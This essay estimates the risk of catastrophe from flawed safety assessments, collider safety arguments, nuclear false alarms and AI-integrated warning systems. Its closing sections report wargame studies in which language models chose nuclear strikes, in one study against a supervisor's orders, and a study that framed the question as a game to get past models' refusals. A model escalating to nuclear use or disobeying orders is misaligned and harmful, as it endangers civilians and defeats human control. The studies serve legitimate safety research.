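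An argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations. In the 19th century, Lord Kelvin estimated the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years from the rate at which it loses heat. He did not know about radioactivity, which produces additional heat, so his theory was inadequate. A model applies a theory to a particular case, and it can fail by leaving out something that matters. Calculations can fail for trivial reasons. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another used metric.

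If T, M and C mean that the theory is adequate, the model is adequate and the calculations are correct, then

P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C).

If the three parts of an argument have, to use invented values, a 99, 98 and 98 per cent chance of being sound, the whole argument has about a 95 per cent chance of being sound. That leaves about a 5 per cent chance of a flaw, even though each part looks reliable.

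Ord and colleagues accepted the objection that, in general, a flawed argument may overstate a danger as well as understate it. But when the stated probability is one in a billion, the true value can be only slightly lower and could be much higher, so doubt about the argument should raise the estimate. For the same reason, doubt about an argument that a catastrophe is almost certain should lower the estimate.

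Another objection is that the doubt never ends, because any supporting argument may also be flawed. Ord and colleagues accepted that some doubt always remains, but a second, independent argument reduces it. If two arguments each have a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. They also applied the formula to their own article. Even if there were a 90 per cent chance that they were wrong and readers should simply believe the report, the estimate in their example would rise from one in a billion to about one in 10 million.

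The reader has to estimate each probability in the formula, and the most uncertain is P(X|not A), the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed. A mistake in a proof does not make its conclusion false. An arithmetical slip in the 1946 report would be little reason to expect the atmosphere to burn, because there would still be strong physical reasons why it could not. If the chance of catastrophe given a flaw were one in a million instead of one in 1,000, the total in the example would be about two in a billion, only twice the stated figure.

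### The safety of particle colliders

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States, smashes atomic nuclei together at very high energies. Before it started, some people feared that it might create strangelets, clumps of a hypothetical form of matter that could convert ordinary nuclei into more of the same matter until the whole Earth was converted.

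Two groups of physicists tried to set an upper limit on the risk using evidence from nature. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, cause similar collisions all the time. If such collisions readily produced dangerous strangelets, the Moon would probably not have survived for 4.5 billion years, and astronomers would see more stars exploding. Dar and colleagues used the evidence from stars to calculate that the risk over ten years of operation was less than two in 100 million. Busza and colleagues used the Moon's survival to calculate upper limits from one in 100,000 to two in 100 billion, depending on their assumptions.

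Kent objected that these limits were not reassuring when the whole population was at stake. With six billion people alive, a probability of two in 100 million means an average of 120 deaths, and one in 100,000 means 60,000. Busza and colleagues wrote in their first version that a limit of about one in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error", but they withdrew such reassurances after Kent criticised them. Dar and colleagues claimed that the collider could safely run for 500 million years, but under their limit the chance that it had destroyed the Earth by then could be as high as about 63 per cent.

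These figures are upper limits, so the true risk may be far smaller or zero. Busza and colleagues also thought that the theoretical arguments against dangerous strangelets were convincing by themselves. Kent argued that people had presented the limits as sufficient without those arguments. For comparison, he calculated that to be consistent with established policy on radiation hazards, the risk of catastrophe would have to be no higher than about one in a million billion per year, even without counting future generations.

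In ordinary research, physicists often ignore a hypothesis that has a 1 per cent chance of being right. *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* warns that when excluding a global catastrophe, even a one in a million chance of error is alarmingly high. It recommends that someone play devil's advocate and look for flaws in the safety case.

One flaw in the argument came to light only in 2005, after RHIC had been running for five years. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that people could only ever observe that their own planet had survived, even if most planets had not, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. After correcting for this, they still concluded that the risk from accelerators was less than one in a trillion per year.

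The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) raised a different fear, that it might create microscopic black holes that would swallow the Earth. *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (Giddings and Mangano, 2008) explains a gap in the cosmic-ray argument here. A black hole created by a cosmic ray hitting the Earth would be moving extremely fast and, if it had no electric charge, might fly straight through the planet, whereas one created in a collider could be slow enough for the Earth's gravity to trap it.

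Their reply rests on more than one argument. According to accepted theory, such black holes would evaporate almost instantly. If the theory were wrong and they lasted, most would start with an electric charge, which would stop even the fast ones inside the Earth or the Sun. Cosmic rays would then have filled both with black holes long ago, yet both still exist. This argument fails only for black holes that lose their charge, which would happen through the same kind of quantum process as evaporation. Anyone who doubts evaporation therefore has little reason to expect black holes without a charge.

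Giddings and Mangano then assumed that stable, uncharged black holes existed anyway. Their growth rate would depend on the distance at which hypothetical extra dimensions begin to change gravity. If that distance is less than about 20 nanometres, a black hole in the Earth would take longer to grow than the solar system has left. If it is more than about 1.5 nanometres, black holes created by cosmic rays would have destroyed dense stars, such as white dwarfs, long before they reached the ages astronomers observe. The two ranges together cover every distance, so the LHC would not be dangerous at any of them. Giddings and Mangano also assumed the fastest possible growth in the Earth and the slowest possible growth in the stars.

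Ord and colleagues praised this structure because each argument partly protects against a failure in the one before, but they did not think it settled the matter. If people would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, and only one in 10,000 arguments of this quality has a serious flaw, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 per cent. They knew of no substantive argument for a value that low. But the structure they praised provides part of one, because a single mistake would be unlikely to defeat all three arguments, so a flaw in one would usually leave the Earth safe.

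The conclusion also applies only to a particular machine. When physicists proposed a collider with much higher energy, Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, had to repeat the analysis for it.

### Applying the formula to a weapons assessment

Suppose an assessment of an AI-integrated warning system claims that accidental launches will occur at most once in 10,000,000 years, the limit Saltini and Pan suggested. Suppose also that the assessment has a 5 per cent chance of a serious flaw, and that with such a flaw the true risk is one in 10,000 per year. All these figures are invented. The overall risk is

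0.0000001 × 0.95 + 0.0001 × 0.05 ≈ 0.0000051 per year,

or about five in 1,000,000, some fifty times the claim.

If engineers added safeguards that reduced the claimed risk tenfold but left the doubt about the assessment unchanged, the overall risk would fall by less than 2 per cent. Checking the assessment would help more. If an independent team found and corrected four out of five serious flaws, the chance of a remaining flaw would fall to 1 per cent and the overall risk to about 1.1 in 1,000,000. For the overall risk to fall to twice the claimed risk, the chance of a flaw would have to be about one in 1,000.

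If the assessment is flawed, the risk may also be higher than one in 10,000. Suppose the flaw meant that the risk was as high as 0.9 per cent per year, Barrett and colleagues' median estimate for the American and Russian systems. The overall risk would then be about 4.5 in 10,000 per year, which is 4,500 times the claimed one in 10,000,000. Nobody knows which value is right, so the formula cannot give a reliable total here. It does show that a claim of one in 10,000,000 is worth little without strong reasons to trust the assessment behind it.

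One advantage physicists had in finding such reasons was that the laws they relied on do not change. Nitrogen nuclei fuse no more readily today than they did in 1945, so the measurements at Oak Ridge applied to every later bomb. But a warning system changes whenever engineers retrain its model, and its operators and procedures change too, so an assessment that was correct when a government approved the system can be wrong a year later.

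Physicists assessing whether a collider could cause a catastrophe also had evidence from nature. The Moon and white dwarfs have survived billions of years of cosmic-ray collisions, often at higher energies than a collider can reach. There is no comparable evidence about how a learned model behaves during a nuclear crisis, and testers cannot make up for this by simulating events that nobody has recorded.

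The physicists also had no adversary, whereas a hostile state may spend years searching for an input that a weapon's assessors overlooked. A flaw that would almost never matter by chance can become dangerous once an enemy finds it, so P(X|not A) is likely to be higher for weapons than for a similar flaw in physics.

Konopinski and his colleagues could also assume the worst about every uncertain quantity and still reach a reassuring conclusion. An assessor who did this for a warning system would assume that the model raises false alarms, that the other sensors repeat its errors, and that leaders believe them. Those assumptions lead to a launch, so the method could not rule one out. It works for a simple physical barrier, such as a mechanical key that no software can turn, because the barrier holds however badly the model behaves.

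Weapons engineers have some advantages, since they can change a design that worries them and run exercises with it. Ord and colleagues recommended checking whether a risk estimate correctly predicts smaller and more common failures. An assessment of a warning system could give the number of false alarms expected each year and the number expected to reach the more serious conferences. If the real numbers were much higher, the assessment would be wrong. If they matched, its account of the early steps would be more credible, but its account of what a president would do would not.

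Ord and colleagues also recommended that separate groups repeat the calculations, and that one team try to assess the risk objectively while a team of devil's advocates tries to demonstrate a danger. Secrecy makes these checks harder for nuclear weapons, because few outsiders can examine the evidence. A government could still give two teams full access and have them use different software and data, much as Livermore checked the Castle Bravo result with its own programs.

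## What decades without nuclear war show

An assessment may contain mistakes, but history seems to provide a test that does not depend on anyone's calculations. The Soviet Union became the second nuclear power when it tested its first bomb in August 1949. No two nuclear powers have fought a nuclear war in the 77 years to 2026.

If the yearly probability of nuclear war is a constant *p*, the chance of *n* years without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 95 per cent confidence, statisticians exclude every value of *p* that would make this chance less than one in 20. The cut-off is about 3/*n*, so 77 years without nuclear war can rule out only yearly probabilities above about 3.9 per cent.

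History therefore excludes a constant risk above about 4 per cent per year. Excluding a risk above one in 10,000,000 per year in the same way would take about 30 million years of peace. The record barely distinguishes between risks below 4 per cent. The chance of 77 peaceful years would be 46 per cent if the risk were 1 per cent per year, which was Hellman's estimate, and almost 100 per cent if it were one in 10,000,000. So the long peace is only about twice as likely in an extremely safe world as in Hellman's. Littlewood and Strigini's formula for a failure-free record gives about a 1.3 per cent chance of nuclear war in the coming year.

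The risk has surely varied, but the rule still limits the average over the 77 years. It does not limit the risk in any single year. Much of the danger may have fallen in the 13 days of the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, and next year could be much safer or more dangerous than the average.

### Five false alarms

Warning systems have falsely reported attacks several times. These alarms tested parts of the chain that the absence of war does not test.

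On 5 October 1960, an American radar at Thule in Greenland detected the Moon rising over Norway, and its computer interpreted the echoes as missiles. The report went to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the American and Canadian headquarters for attack warning. According to David Wright's *The Moon and Nuclear War* (2015), the computer reported an attack with 99.9 per cent certainty. Accounts differ on how seriously NORAD took the report. Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* repeats a claim by the Union of Concerned Scientists that NORAD went to its maximum alert level. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), which draws on a declassified official history, says officers quickly understood that the report was false. According to RTVI's summary of an article in the journal *Survival* by the political scientist Nathan Orlando, the radar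 station corrected the error before NORAD had told the president.

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens falsely showed a mass Soviet attack. Staff were testing software that simulated such an attack, and its output somehow reached the live display. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape, which the National Security Archive calls a distortion. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the failure. Ten fighters took off, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. Robert Gates, a former White House official, wrote that President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was a minute from calling Carter when he learned that it was a false alarm.

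Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the incident to Carter in a memo, which Odom (1979) passed to Brzezinski in *NORAD False Alarm*. The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles, but the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected none. Officers at other command posts received some sensor data directly, so they noticed the contradiction within a minute. Brown wrote that they had conclusively dismissed the threat in less than six minutes. However, the National Security Archive later reported in a headline that, eight minutes after the warning, NORAD concluded that an "attack was underway". The two accounts are hard to reconcile, and Brown had a reason to present his department's system favourably.

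The alarm of 3 June 1980 lasted longer. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) traced it to a faulty chip in equipment that sent NORAD's data to other command posts. The chip randomly replaced zeros with twos in the missile count. Strategic Air Command ordered its bomber crews to start their engines. According to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another command post's display soon showed 220 missiles as having already landed. The emergency conference ended 32 minutes after the first false display. Officers had suspected an error from the start because the sensors showed nothing and the numbers followed no logical pattern.

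The same equipment had produced a six-second false display on 28 May, and it failed again on 6 June. Hart and Goldwater wrote that NORAD reproduced the mistake that day while searching for its cause. But Brown told Carter in July that NORAD could not get the suspected chip to fail again in tests, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside that sentence.

In September 1983, Soviet satellites registered sunlight reflected from clouds as missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported the alert as a false alarm. He said in an interview that he called his superiors after two minutes.

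On 25 January 1995, Russian officers mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a weapon. Smithsonian magazine's *When Russian Radar Mistook a Norwegian Scientific Rocket for a U.S. Missile* explains that scientists had launched it to study the northern lights. Norway had announced the launch, but the notice had not reached the radar crew. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase. The alarm ended within minutes, once tracking showed that the rocket was not heading for Russia. Unlike the others, this alarm began with the correct detection of a rocket, so a second type of sensor would have confirmed the launch.

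### How close 1983 came

The popular account of the 1983 alarm is that Petrov saved the world. Nazir and Imtiaz wrote that a retaliatory strike would have been "almost certain" if he had reported the attack as real, and Orlando made much the same claim. Bruce Blair, an American specialist in nuclear command, also thought Soviet leaders with only a couple of minutes to decide would have retaliated.

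*The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020), from the Russian research institute PIR Center, gives a very different account. It relies on Vasily Lata, a retired general, who said that the satellite system was still on trial and not yet connected to the control loop. Petrov's duty was to report the signal, and a higher centre would have compared it with data from other sensors before informing anyone who could order a launch. The article also describes how Petrov's account changed in interviews over the years. He sometimes said that the lack of visual confirmation from the operators watching the monitors had helped him decide, and sometimes that he was forbidden to use their information.

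Lata had his own reasons to defend the Soviet system, and the article's hostility to Western journalists makes it unreliable on Petrov's character. The argument about procedure is stronger. Several command centres stood between Petrov and the leadership, and the computer sent its alarm up the chain automatically. Soviet forces were also organised mainly to absorb an attack and then retaliate. On this view, even if the leaders had believed the satellite warning, they would at most have issued a preliminary command to prepare the forces, and would have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before launching.

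Doctrine is an imperfect guide to what frightened leaders would have done in 1983, when tensions were high. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) quotes a secret American review from 1990, which concluded that the United States might have inadvertently placed relations with the Soviet Union on "a hair trigger". That review concerned the wider war scare and is not evidence about Petrov's alarm. Petrov made a good decision under great stress, but he was probably one barrier among several, and nobody knows how well the others would have worked.

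### Near misses or working safeguards

Hart and Goldwater also counted lesser-known alarms. From January 1979 to June 1980, American officers held 3,703 routine missile display conferences, the first stage of assessment, and another 147 to evaluate possible threats to North America. Four alarms reached the next stage, a threat assessment conference. The senators reported that officers had never convened a missile attack conference, the stage that brings in the president.

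These numbers can support two opposite arguments. Safeguards stopped every error, usually long before it reached the president, and Hart and Goldwater denied that the United States had come close to nuclear war. But GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, found that the false warnings had "nearly caused an international crisis". Brown's statements to Carter support both arguments. In early June 1980 he told Carter that the alarms had further weakened his confidence in the computers and that the situation was very serious, though he still trusted the safeguards. A few days later, advising Carter on how to answer questions, Brown wrote in *False Missile Alerts* (1980) that there was "no chance" of an irretrievable action based on ambiguous computer data.

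The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are unavoidable in systems where both small faults can combine in ways nobody foresaw (interactive complexity) and one step follows another too quickly for people to intervene (tight coupling). Extra safeguards may not help, because they add complexity.

The 1980 alarm fits this description well. NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a test message to check that its lines were open. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. One faulty chip turned this safety check into a false warning. The American response could also have alarmed the Soviets. When journalists asked whether Soviet officers might detect an American alert and start one of their own, a Pentagon official replied that he hoped the Soviet system was as secure as the American one.

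Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, compared Perrow's theory with its main rival in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). The rival theory came from researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, who had studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, where people do dangerous work with very few accidents. They attributed this to leaders who put safety first, redundancy, constant training and a habit of learning from mistakes. Sagan found a long list of dangerous incidents in the archives of the nuclear forces, which had seemed to be another such success. During the Cuban crisis, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at an intruder, probably a bear, and raised the alarm. A wiring fault set off the wrong alarm at an airfield in Wisconsin, and pilots ran to nuclear-armed interceptors. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway.

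Sagan concluded that the evidence favoured Perrow. He also argued that military organisations learn badly, because officials who blame a cheap chip or a careless operator do not have to question the system's design. The documents offer some support for this. Before the 1979 alarm, NORAD had asked for a separate computer for tests, but its superiors had refused for lack of funds. Marshal Shulman, a State Department adviser, wrote after that alarm that false alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that the complacency about them disturbed him. A software change installed after the false alarm of 3 June 1980 failed to catch the same error on 6 June.

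La Porte replied in *A Strawman Speaks Up* (1994) that his group had described how some organisations perform so well, and had never claimed that good organisation could prevent all accidents. He did not see the two theories as direct competitors. The documents also support him. After the alarms, the Air Force built a separate test centre for $16 million and changed the format of the line-checking message. Instructions also required bomber command's duty officers, under most conditions, to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data before alerting crews. These changes dealt with known causes, and in 1985 GAO found that the false events had not stopped.

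Both theories allow for near misses, so a list of near misses cannot show which theory is right. Perrow's theory also does not predict how often accidents will happen, and an accident that is inevitable in the long run can still happen only once in 100,000 years.

The conditions of each alarm are more informative than the number of alarms. In 1979 and 1980 the errors arose after the sensors had taken their readings, and officers could check them against working sensors. The alarms also came outside an acute crisis. Sagan thought officials might have gone further if Soviet missile tests had taken place at the same time. That was plausible, because a Soviet training launch in March 1980 had by itself caused a threat assessment conference. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, noted that one missile's possible targets included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon.

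### From alarms to a yearly risk

If the five main alarms count as serious and 1980 is treated as one case, there has been about one serious alarm every 15 years since 1949. The yearly risk from such alarms is this rate multiplied by the chance that an alarm leads to a launch. That chance was also the weakest input in Barrett and colleagues' model. The values in the first column here are assumptions.

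| Chance that a serious alarm leads to a launch | Yearly risk | Chance that all five alarms end harmlessly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 3 | 2.2% | 13% |
| 1 in 10 | 0.65% | 59% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.065% | 95% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 154,000 | 99.95% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 million | 99.9995% |

The yearly risk varies by a factor of more than 300,000 across the rows of the table, and five harmless alarms are compatible with all of them. At 95 per cent confidence, the five alarms rule out only a chance above about 45 per cent that an alarm leads to war. At one alarm every 15 years, that limit corresponds to a yearly risk of about 3 per cent, only slightly tighter than the 4 per cent limit from the absence of war alone.

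To choose a row, an analyst has to decide how many barriers were left when each alarm ended. An analyst who accepts the popular account of 1983, in which only one officer's judgement prevented a launch, will choose a row near the top, while one who counts the same number of alarms but thinks Soviet leaders would have waited for explosions will choose a much lower row.

Including the 147 conferences on possible threats does not reduce the upper limit on the yearly chance of a launch. The additional alarms make the limit per alarm much lower, but almost 100 such conferences happened each year, and multiplying the limit per alarm by that rate cancels the reduction.

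### Alarms of a new kind

Safeguards designed after one alarm may not stop the next if it has a different cause. Statisticians have a method for estimating how often that will happen. Alan Turing developed it while breaking German codes in the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. Under the Good–Turing estimate, the chance that the next event is of a new kind is roughly

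(number of kinds seen exactly once) / (number of events seen).

If many kinds of thing have been seen only once, there are probably many more that have not been seen yet. If a birdwatcher has seen 100 birds, and ten of them were the only one of their species in that group, the chance that the next bird belongs to a species not yet seen is about 10 per cent.

Each of the five main alarms had a different cause: the Moon, test data, a faulty chip, sunlight and a research rocket. One way to estimate the chance that the next alarm will have a new cause is to take the share of past alarms whose cause has occurred only once. Here that share is five out of five, or 100 per cent. The figure cannot be taken literally, but it suggests that the list of causes is far from complete.

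A longer list gives a lower figure. The chip caused three alarms, on 28 May, 3 June and 6 June 1980. Two more threat assessment conferences followed the Soviet training launch of March 1980 and an error on 3 October 1979, when a radar in Oregon mistook a falling piece of a rocket for a submarine-launched missile. William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, took the October call at four in the morning, and National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) quotes him as wondering "how to use the remaining four or five minutes". The list now has nine alarms, six of which had a cause that appears only once.

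The result also depends on what counts as a kind. An analyst could use only three kinds: sensors misreading something natural, equipment producing false data, and people misidentifying real rockets or their debris.

| Alarms counted | Every cause is its own kind | Three broad kinds |
|---|---|---|
| The five main alarms | 5 of 5 (100%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| All nine alarms | 6 of 9 (67%) | 0 of 9 (0%) |

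The choice between narrow and broad kinds of false alarm should depend on the safeguard being judged. Narrow kinds work for judging filters, because a filter that removes echoes from the Moon does nothing about sunlight on clouds. Broad kinds are better for judging the procedure of comparing NORAD's display with the sensors, because it exposes false data whatever the cause.

These figures are only illustrative, because the list is tiny and not a random sample. Journalists and historians remember the strangest cases, and false warnings from the Cuban crisis stayed almost unknown for many years. Most Soviet and Russian alarms are still secret. Including the thousands of routine conferences, most of which presumably had familiar causes, would bring the estimate close to zero. But officers recognise familiar causes early, so the alarms that reach senior commanders are more likely to have new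 causes. GAO considered the failures of 1979 and 1980 preventable, but still wrote that "no system can be built to cover all exceptions".

### What survivors can observe

The record may also mislead because only survivors can examine it, a problem Tegmark and Bostrom raised about particle colliders. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom generalized this point in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), arguing that people who estimate a catastrophe's frequency from their own past will underestimate it if the catastrophe could have wiped out everyone who might have counted it.

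In their simplest model, a catastrophe occurs with probability *P* and, if it does, causes extinction with probability *Q*. Among the histories that still contain people, the share with a catastrophe in their past is

*P*(1 − *Q*) / (1 − *PQ*).

If the catastrophe had a probability *P* of 10 per cent and *Q* were 90 per cent (both invented values), only about 1.1 per cent of surviving populations would have it in their past. If *Q* is zero, the formula gives *P* and the effect disappears.

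The main reason to doubt that the effect matters much for nuclear war is that even a very large war would probably leave survivors who knew it had happened. If *Q* were 1 per cent, surviving populations would find a war in their past 9.9 per cent of the time, almost exactly the true probability. A single city destroyed after a false alarm would leave billions of witnesses. The absence of such an event since 1949 is therefore ordinary evidence, and any correction applies mainly to wars that would kill everyone.

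Some philosophers reject the inference even for extinction. Teruji Thomas argued in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that our inability to observe our own extinction does not bias estimates in the way Ćirković and colleagues claimed. An older example by the philosopher John Leslie shows why this is plausible. A firing squad of skilled marksmen all miss their prisoner. He could not have observed his own death, but he can still reasonably suspect that they meant to miss, because he was far more likely to survive if they did. Similarly, humanity's survival is more likely in a safe world than in a dangerous one, so it should count as some evidence of safety.

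A defender of the anthropic shadow can reply that anyone who asks the question has already survived, whether the world is safe or dangerous, so survival is not evidence for either. The two sides disagree about whether one's own existence counts as evidence. The critics have the better argument in the firing squad case, but even if we accept it, the record does not support a stronger conclusion than the 4 per cent limit.

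### A record of a different process

All these calculations assume that the future will resemble the past. AI in warning systems would change how false alarms arise and how people catch them, so the 4 per cent limit might no longer apply.

AI could raise the risk. In 1979 and 1980, officers recognised the errors because some sensor data reached them without passing through NORAD's computers. A single model serving every command post would remove that check. Orlando argued that AI copes badly with unfamiliar situations, and the most serious past alarms often had unfamiliar causes. Past alarms have also involved new or unfinished systems. Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964* dates the authorisation of the Thule radar system to 1958, only two years before the Moon alarm. NORAD's computer system was still incomplete in 1979 and 1980, and the Soviet satellites were still undergoing trials in 1983.

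AI could also lower the risk. Software could compare a display with the raw sensor data within a second, a check that took officers about a minute, or recognise a falling rocket body that confused an older radar. Nazir and Imtiaz described a "default-to-delay" proposal, under which anomalous data would automatically slow the system down instead of speeding up the alert. That would give officers more time to question an alarm, although it could also delay their response to a real attack.

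Each new model also restarts the record, and its first years without nuclear war will provide little evidence of whether it has raised or lowered the risk. Suppose, using invented figures, that the yearly risk was 0.3 per cent before AI, and that AI either lowers it to 0.1 per cent or raises it to 1 per cent. The chance of ten years without a nuclear war is about 99 per cent in the first case and 90 per cent in the second.

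## What tests and incidents with AI systems show

A new AI system would need decades to build up a useful record, but researchers can already run it through a simulated crisis thousands of times. Accidents with systems already in use provide further evidence. A single clear case in a test or an accident is enough to show that a dangerous behaviour can occur. Estimating how often it occurs under test conditions takes many repetitions. Governments most need to know how often it would occur in military service, which requires records of actual use or good reason to think that the test resembles that use.

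### Simulated crises

Most of these experiments use large language models, the kind of learned model behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. An early example is *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* by Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024). They had models govern eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days. Each day, every country chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade negotiations to a nuclear attack, and a separate model described the consequences. Rivera and colleagues ran each of five models ten times in each of three starting situations, one peaceful, one after an invasion and one after a cyberattack.

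All five models escalated at the start, and none de-escalated to a statistically significant degree over the 14 days. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never took nuclear action. Nuclear actions made up 0.1 to 0.2 per cent of those taken by GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. Because the eight countries together took hundreds of actions in each run, GPT-3.5 averaged 1.2 nuclear actions per run even when the scenario began peacefully. A version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training chose nuclear actions about 7 per cent of the time, and once justified a nuclear attack with the words "We have it! Let's use it."

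Rivera and colleagues presented their work as a proof of concept. It showed that models on sale in 2023 could choose nuclear attack in a simulation that began without conflict, although some of the countries had clashing goals. According to Fujimoto and Benz, a 2025 study of 12 later models by Xu and colleagues also found simulated nuclear strikes, in violation of a supervisor's orders, and found that better reasoning did not prevent them.

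Rivera and colleagues had no human players, so they could not say whether people would have done better. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gave one wargame to both 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, and three OpenAI models, each of which simulated whole teams. In the game, an American aircraft carrier group meets many Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. Teams first recommend rules for opening fire and for using a new AI weapon. The president then orders the weapon's use. It misfires and causes Chinese casualties, and the teams plan a response. The game offers 21 actions, none of them nuclear.

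How often GPT-3.5 chose an action did not differ significantly from the experts' rate for 16 of the 21 actions. The same was true of ten actions for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o, so the more capable models resembled the experts less. All three models were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more willing to let the AI weapon select targets. ChinaTalk's introduction to its discussion of nuclear weapons and AI describes AI systems in wargames as more trigger-happy than humans, which this experiment only partly supports.

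The models were poor substitutes for people in other ways. Describing every player as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference to the results. The simulated players also rarely disagreed, even when instructed to. Of the teams that began with de-escalation, 65 per cent of the expert teams and 86 per cent of those simulated by GPT-4o turned aggressive in the second stage. An armed force that used these models to predict how a particular group of leaders would behave could therefore be badly misled, even if the models were not too aggressive on average.

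### Newer models and larger experiments

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against one another as leaders of two nuclear-armed states. The models played 21 games totalling 329 turns. In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move and announced an intention. It then chose one of 30 actions, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The action could differ from the announced intention.

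Payne reported tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of the games and threats of strategic nuclear attack in 76 per cent. An all-out nuclear attack occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action, and the simulation's random accidents turned it into an all-out attack.

The 95 per cent figure may overstate how often the models used nuclear weapons. Payne counts every action on his list from "limited nuclear use" upwards, and two of the higher actions are threats or preparations to attack cities. A game in which a state made such a threat without firing anything could therefore count as nuclear use. A state could also enter this category by accident, because every nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of becoming a more extreme one. Even so, the models often escalated far beyond anything nuclear-armed states have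 done to each other since 1945.

In the largest and newest experiment, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis. They varied the country the model was advising and, in the crisis scenarios, added sentences that stressed the threat to the country's survival and raised a nuclear strike as an option. Eight models answered each of the resulting 9,514 prompts five times, producing about 380,000 answers.

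In the escalation scenarios, the models could recommend no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. No model recommended nuclear use in more than 1.9 per cent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended it. The models recommended nuclear threats much more often, in 8 to 22 per cent of answers depending on the model. These rates have firmer statistical support than Payne's, which come from only 21 games. But each answer was a single recommendation, with no opponent to respond to it, so the rates do not show how a crisis would develop over several rounds.

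### Why the rates differ so much

The rules of a simulation can reward escalation. In Payne's game, the state that takes the more extreme action gains territory in proportion to the difference between the two actions, and a large enough lead wins outright. A state that makes a concession usually loses territory under these rules, yet Payne found it puzzling and somewhat alarming that the models never chose any of the eight concessions on the list. Payne hid the numerical values of the actions from the models, but they could see how each turn had changed the balance.

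The scenario texts also encouraged escalation. One stated that the side that struck first would probably survive and that the side that hesitated faced "total annihilation". Gemini launched its deliberate all-out attack in that scenario, by the fourth turn. Another text told the leader to consider all options because defeat would destroy the regime. Payne answered a related objection, that echoes of the Cold War had steered the models, by noting that the models behaved very differently from one another in the same situations. So the models' own tendencies matter, but the experiment cannot show how often the models would escalate under rules and texts that rewarded restraint.

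Deadlines also seem to matter. GPT-5.2 reached the level of limited nuclear use in one of its six games without a short deadline and in all eight of its games with one. Payne acknowledged that he could not fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios, because the games with deadlines also involved different crises.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) used a simpler and more extreme design, in which nine models each advised a country on the last move of a ten-round contest for a resource. Only that country had nuclear weapons, so launching them guaranteed victory with no risk of retaliation. Touchent told the models that this was an academic simulation and that the leadership expected to win, and did not mention civilians. Touchent presented the decision as a game because several models refuse to answer when asked directly whether to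 launch a nuclear strike.

Four of the nine models launched in at least 83 per cent of runs in every situation and language tested. Others were very sensitive to language. When its side was already winning comfortably, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of runs in English and in none of 30 runs in Japanese, though with so few runs the true rate in Japanese could still be as high as 9.5 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. In a follow-up test, Touchent added an instruction to the English prompt about which language to reason in, with no information about the crisis. The launch rate rose from 40 to 93 per cent when the model was told to do all its reasoning in English, and was 37 per cent when it was told to do so in Japanese.

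GPT-5.2 took part in three of these studies, so its results show how much the conditions matter.

| Experiment | Situation | Result for GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Touchent | Last move of a game in which launching guarantees victory and the opponent cannot retaliate | Nuclear launch in 93 to 100% of runs, depending on situation and language |
| Payne, with a short deadline | Crisis between two nuclear powers | Limited nuclear use or a more extreme action in 8 of 8 games |
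| Payne, without a short deadline | Crisis between two nuclear powers | Limited nuclear use or a more extreme action in 1 of 6 games |
| Jensen and colleagues | One recommendation in a crisis, chosen from five options | Nuclear use in under 2% of answers |

The rows use different units, because a single game in Payne's experiment contains many decisions, while the other two experiments count single answers. But units alone cannot explain why the same model launched almost every time in one experiment and almost never recommended nuclear use in another. A model's "nuclear launch rate" depends mostly on the situation, so the rate is incomplete without a description of that situation.

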